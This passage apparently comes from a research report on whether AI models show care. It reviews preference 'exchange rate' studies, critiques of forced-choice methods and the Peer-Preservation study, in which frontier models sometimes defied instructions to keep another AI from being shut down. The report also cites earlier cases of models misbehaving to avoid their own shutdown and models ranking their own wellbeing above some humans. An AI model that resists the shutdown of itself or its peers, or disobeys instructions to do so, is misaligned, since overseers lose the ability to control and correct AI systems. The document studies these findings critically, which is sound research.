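The researchers could then calculate how many units of one thing a model would exchange for one of another. GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of "certain humans". The last finding doesn't show that it values AI systems above people in general.

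These exchange rates are easy to misread. If two curves have the same slope *k*, the rate between them is

$$\text{rate} = e^{(c_1 - c_2)/k}$$

A rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> if the slope is 1, but only 0.69 if the slope is 0.3. A model may therefore trade ten lives for one because it strongly favours one group, or because it slightly favours that group and hardly responds to the number of lives.

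The middle-class American is a capable human, and nothing about the AI suggests that it is in trouble. A model that based its care on helplessness would care little about either, so helplessness doesn't predict a preference for the AI. Something else would have to explain that preference, such as the AI's resemblance to the model that is choosing. The comparison didn't vary how helpless the person or the AI was.

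### What a forced choice can hide

Several researchers doubt that such choices reveal values at all. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared two scales for asking a model how it valued lives in different countries. One had five points, including a neutral middle, and the other had four points and no middle. Scores were fairly even across countries with the neutral option, but a ranking appeared without it, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. Because this test compared countries, it casts doubt on the comparison between people and AI only by analogy.

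*Mind the Gap* (January 2026) suggests that the problem is widespread. It let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they valued, and the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. An indifferent model that has to choose may decide based on some trivial difference, perhaps consistently. Its choices would then look firm even though it barely preferred either option. If the model also responds weakly to numbers, this tiny preference could produce a dramatic exchange rate.

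*From Stability to Inconsistency* (April 2025) found important inconsistencies in models' moral preferences when it sampled several phrasings of a question instead of one.

On the other side, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (August 2026), a study of models' taste in films, argues that developers train models to hedge when asked for an opinion. An answer of "equal" may then be trained hedging, and forcing a choice can reveal associations that the hedging hides. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that their results also held up when they translated the questions into seven languages or changed the phrasing. That makes pure noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't answer Khan and colleagues' objection, because the translated questions still forced a choice.

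The sinking-boat dilemmas avoid this problem because the models could say that they couldn't decide, and the models still chose the human. The evidence that models prefer people to dogs is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o prefers AI systems to certain people.

Even a real preference might not lead to action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) measured how seven models ranked various outcomes, then gave them writing and translation tasks with a highly or poorly ranked outcome as the consequence. The models did not write better for outcomes they ranked highly, although other cues in the instructions did change the quality of their work. A ranking that doesn't change a model's behaviour wouldn't count as care in this report's sense, however consistent it was.

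### Models that protected other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) studied actions instead of rankings. It gave models office tasks that, if done faithfully, would lead to another AI model being shut down. Nobody asked them to protect the other model, but all eight models tested sometimes did so, against their instructions. The eight were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). They most often protected models that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but also protected some that had been uncooperative or hostile.

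If the intended target is humans, this looks like a false positive. Whether it involves care at all depends on why the models did it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn (2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*) that her team didn't know. In a blog post quoted by Rogelberg (2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*), the researchers suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

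According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, wrote, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation."

Axios also reports that some critics think the results may reflect the set-up of the experiment more than any cooperation between AI systems, perhaps because the models realised they were in a test. In March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers found that earlier cases of models misbehaving to avoid their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed how important their goal was. The behaviour almost disappeared without such wording. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording, which answers the objection about prompts, but the models may still have realised they were in a test.

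A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated parts of the experiment on five of the models. The basic pattern, including the stronger protection of trusted partners, held in most scenarios. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to the original results, but rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged set-up and also got different results from before. Google may have altered the model in the meantime.

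The replication added a comparison that helps to separate the explanations. It replaced the AI that faced shutdown with a human employee who faced dismissal, and kept the history of cooperation the same. Across the four models in this test, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The table compares the main results with what each explanation would most simply predict:

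| Explanation | A hostile AI | A trusted AI compared with a hostile one | An AI compared with a human employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care set off by vulnerability | protected | no difference | no difference if equally vulnerable |
| General aversion to harm | protected | no difference | no difference if the harm is equal |
| Loyalty to similar systems | protected | no difference | AI protected more |
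| Imitation of stories about colleagues | depends on the story | trusted one protected more | depends on the story |
| Result | sometimes protected | trusted one protected more | no significant difference |

Loyalty to similar systems fits the results worst, because it predicts a gap between the AI and the human that the replication didn't find. The replication doesn't rule it out, though, because most conditions had only 50 runs, and with rates near one half, chance could produce a gap of almost 20 percentage points between two such conditions. The stakes also differ, since someone who loses a job can find another, while a deleted model may be gone for good. If a model treated deletion as the greater loss, protecting both equally could mean that it gave more weight to the human.

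A response to vulnerability and an aversion to harm predict the same results here. Every AI in the experiment faced a shutdown it could not prevent, so the researchers varied trust but not helplessness. The AI resembles the helpless-looking non-human in the original four cases, and the employee is a capable human in temporary need. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how defenceless the other party seemed while keeping the harm the same. Neither explanation alone accounts for the extra protection given to trusted partners.

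Some of what the models wrote suggests a concern about harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly objected to shutting down its partner, called the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", and argued that the partner deserved an appeal. Kahn points out that Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of its retired models. Claude might have learned from this that deleting a model is serious. But the reasons a model gives for an action may not be what caused it.

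Another proposal is that safety training teaches models too broad an idea of harm, covering software as well as people. If so, the behaviour should grow stronger as that training proceeds. The replication tested this in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training. The total rate of protective misbehaviour stayed about the same across three stages. However, the first version had already received some training as an assistant, which could have been the source of the behaviour. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected their partners less, though not at every step up in size.

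Imitation is the hardest explanation to test. Human writing has many stories of people who stand by a colleague and some of people who save a rival, so imitation could have fitted almost any result. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, its partner would "lose its partner", which could be a line from one of these stories. Researchers could test imitation by stating in advance which stories they expect a model to follow, then giving it a situation where following those stories would lead to a different action than an aversion to harm would.

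The example of the human employee also shows that a model can care about an intended target and still act wrongly. Its designers might generally want it to help people, but they would still object to it breaking its instructions to save someone's job.
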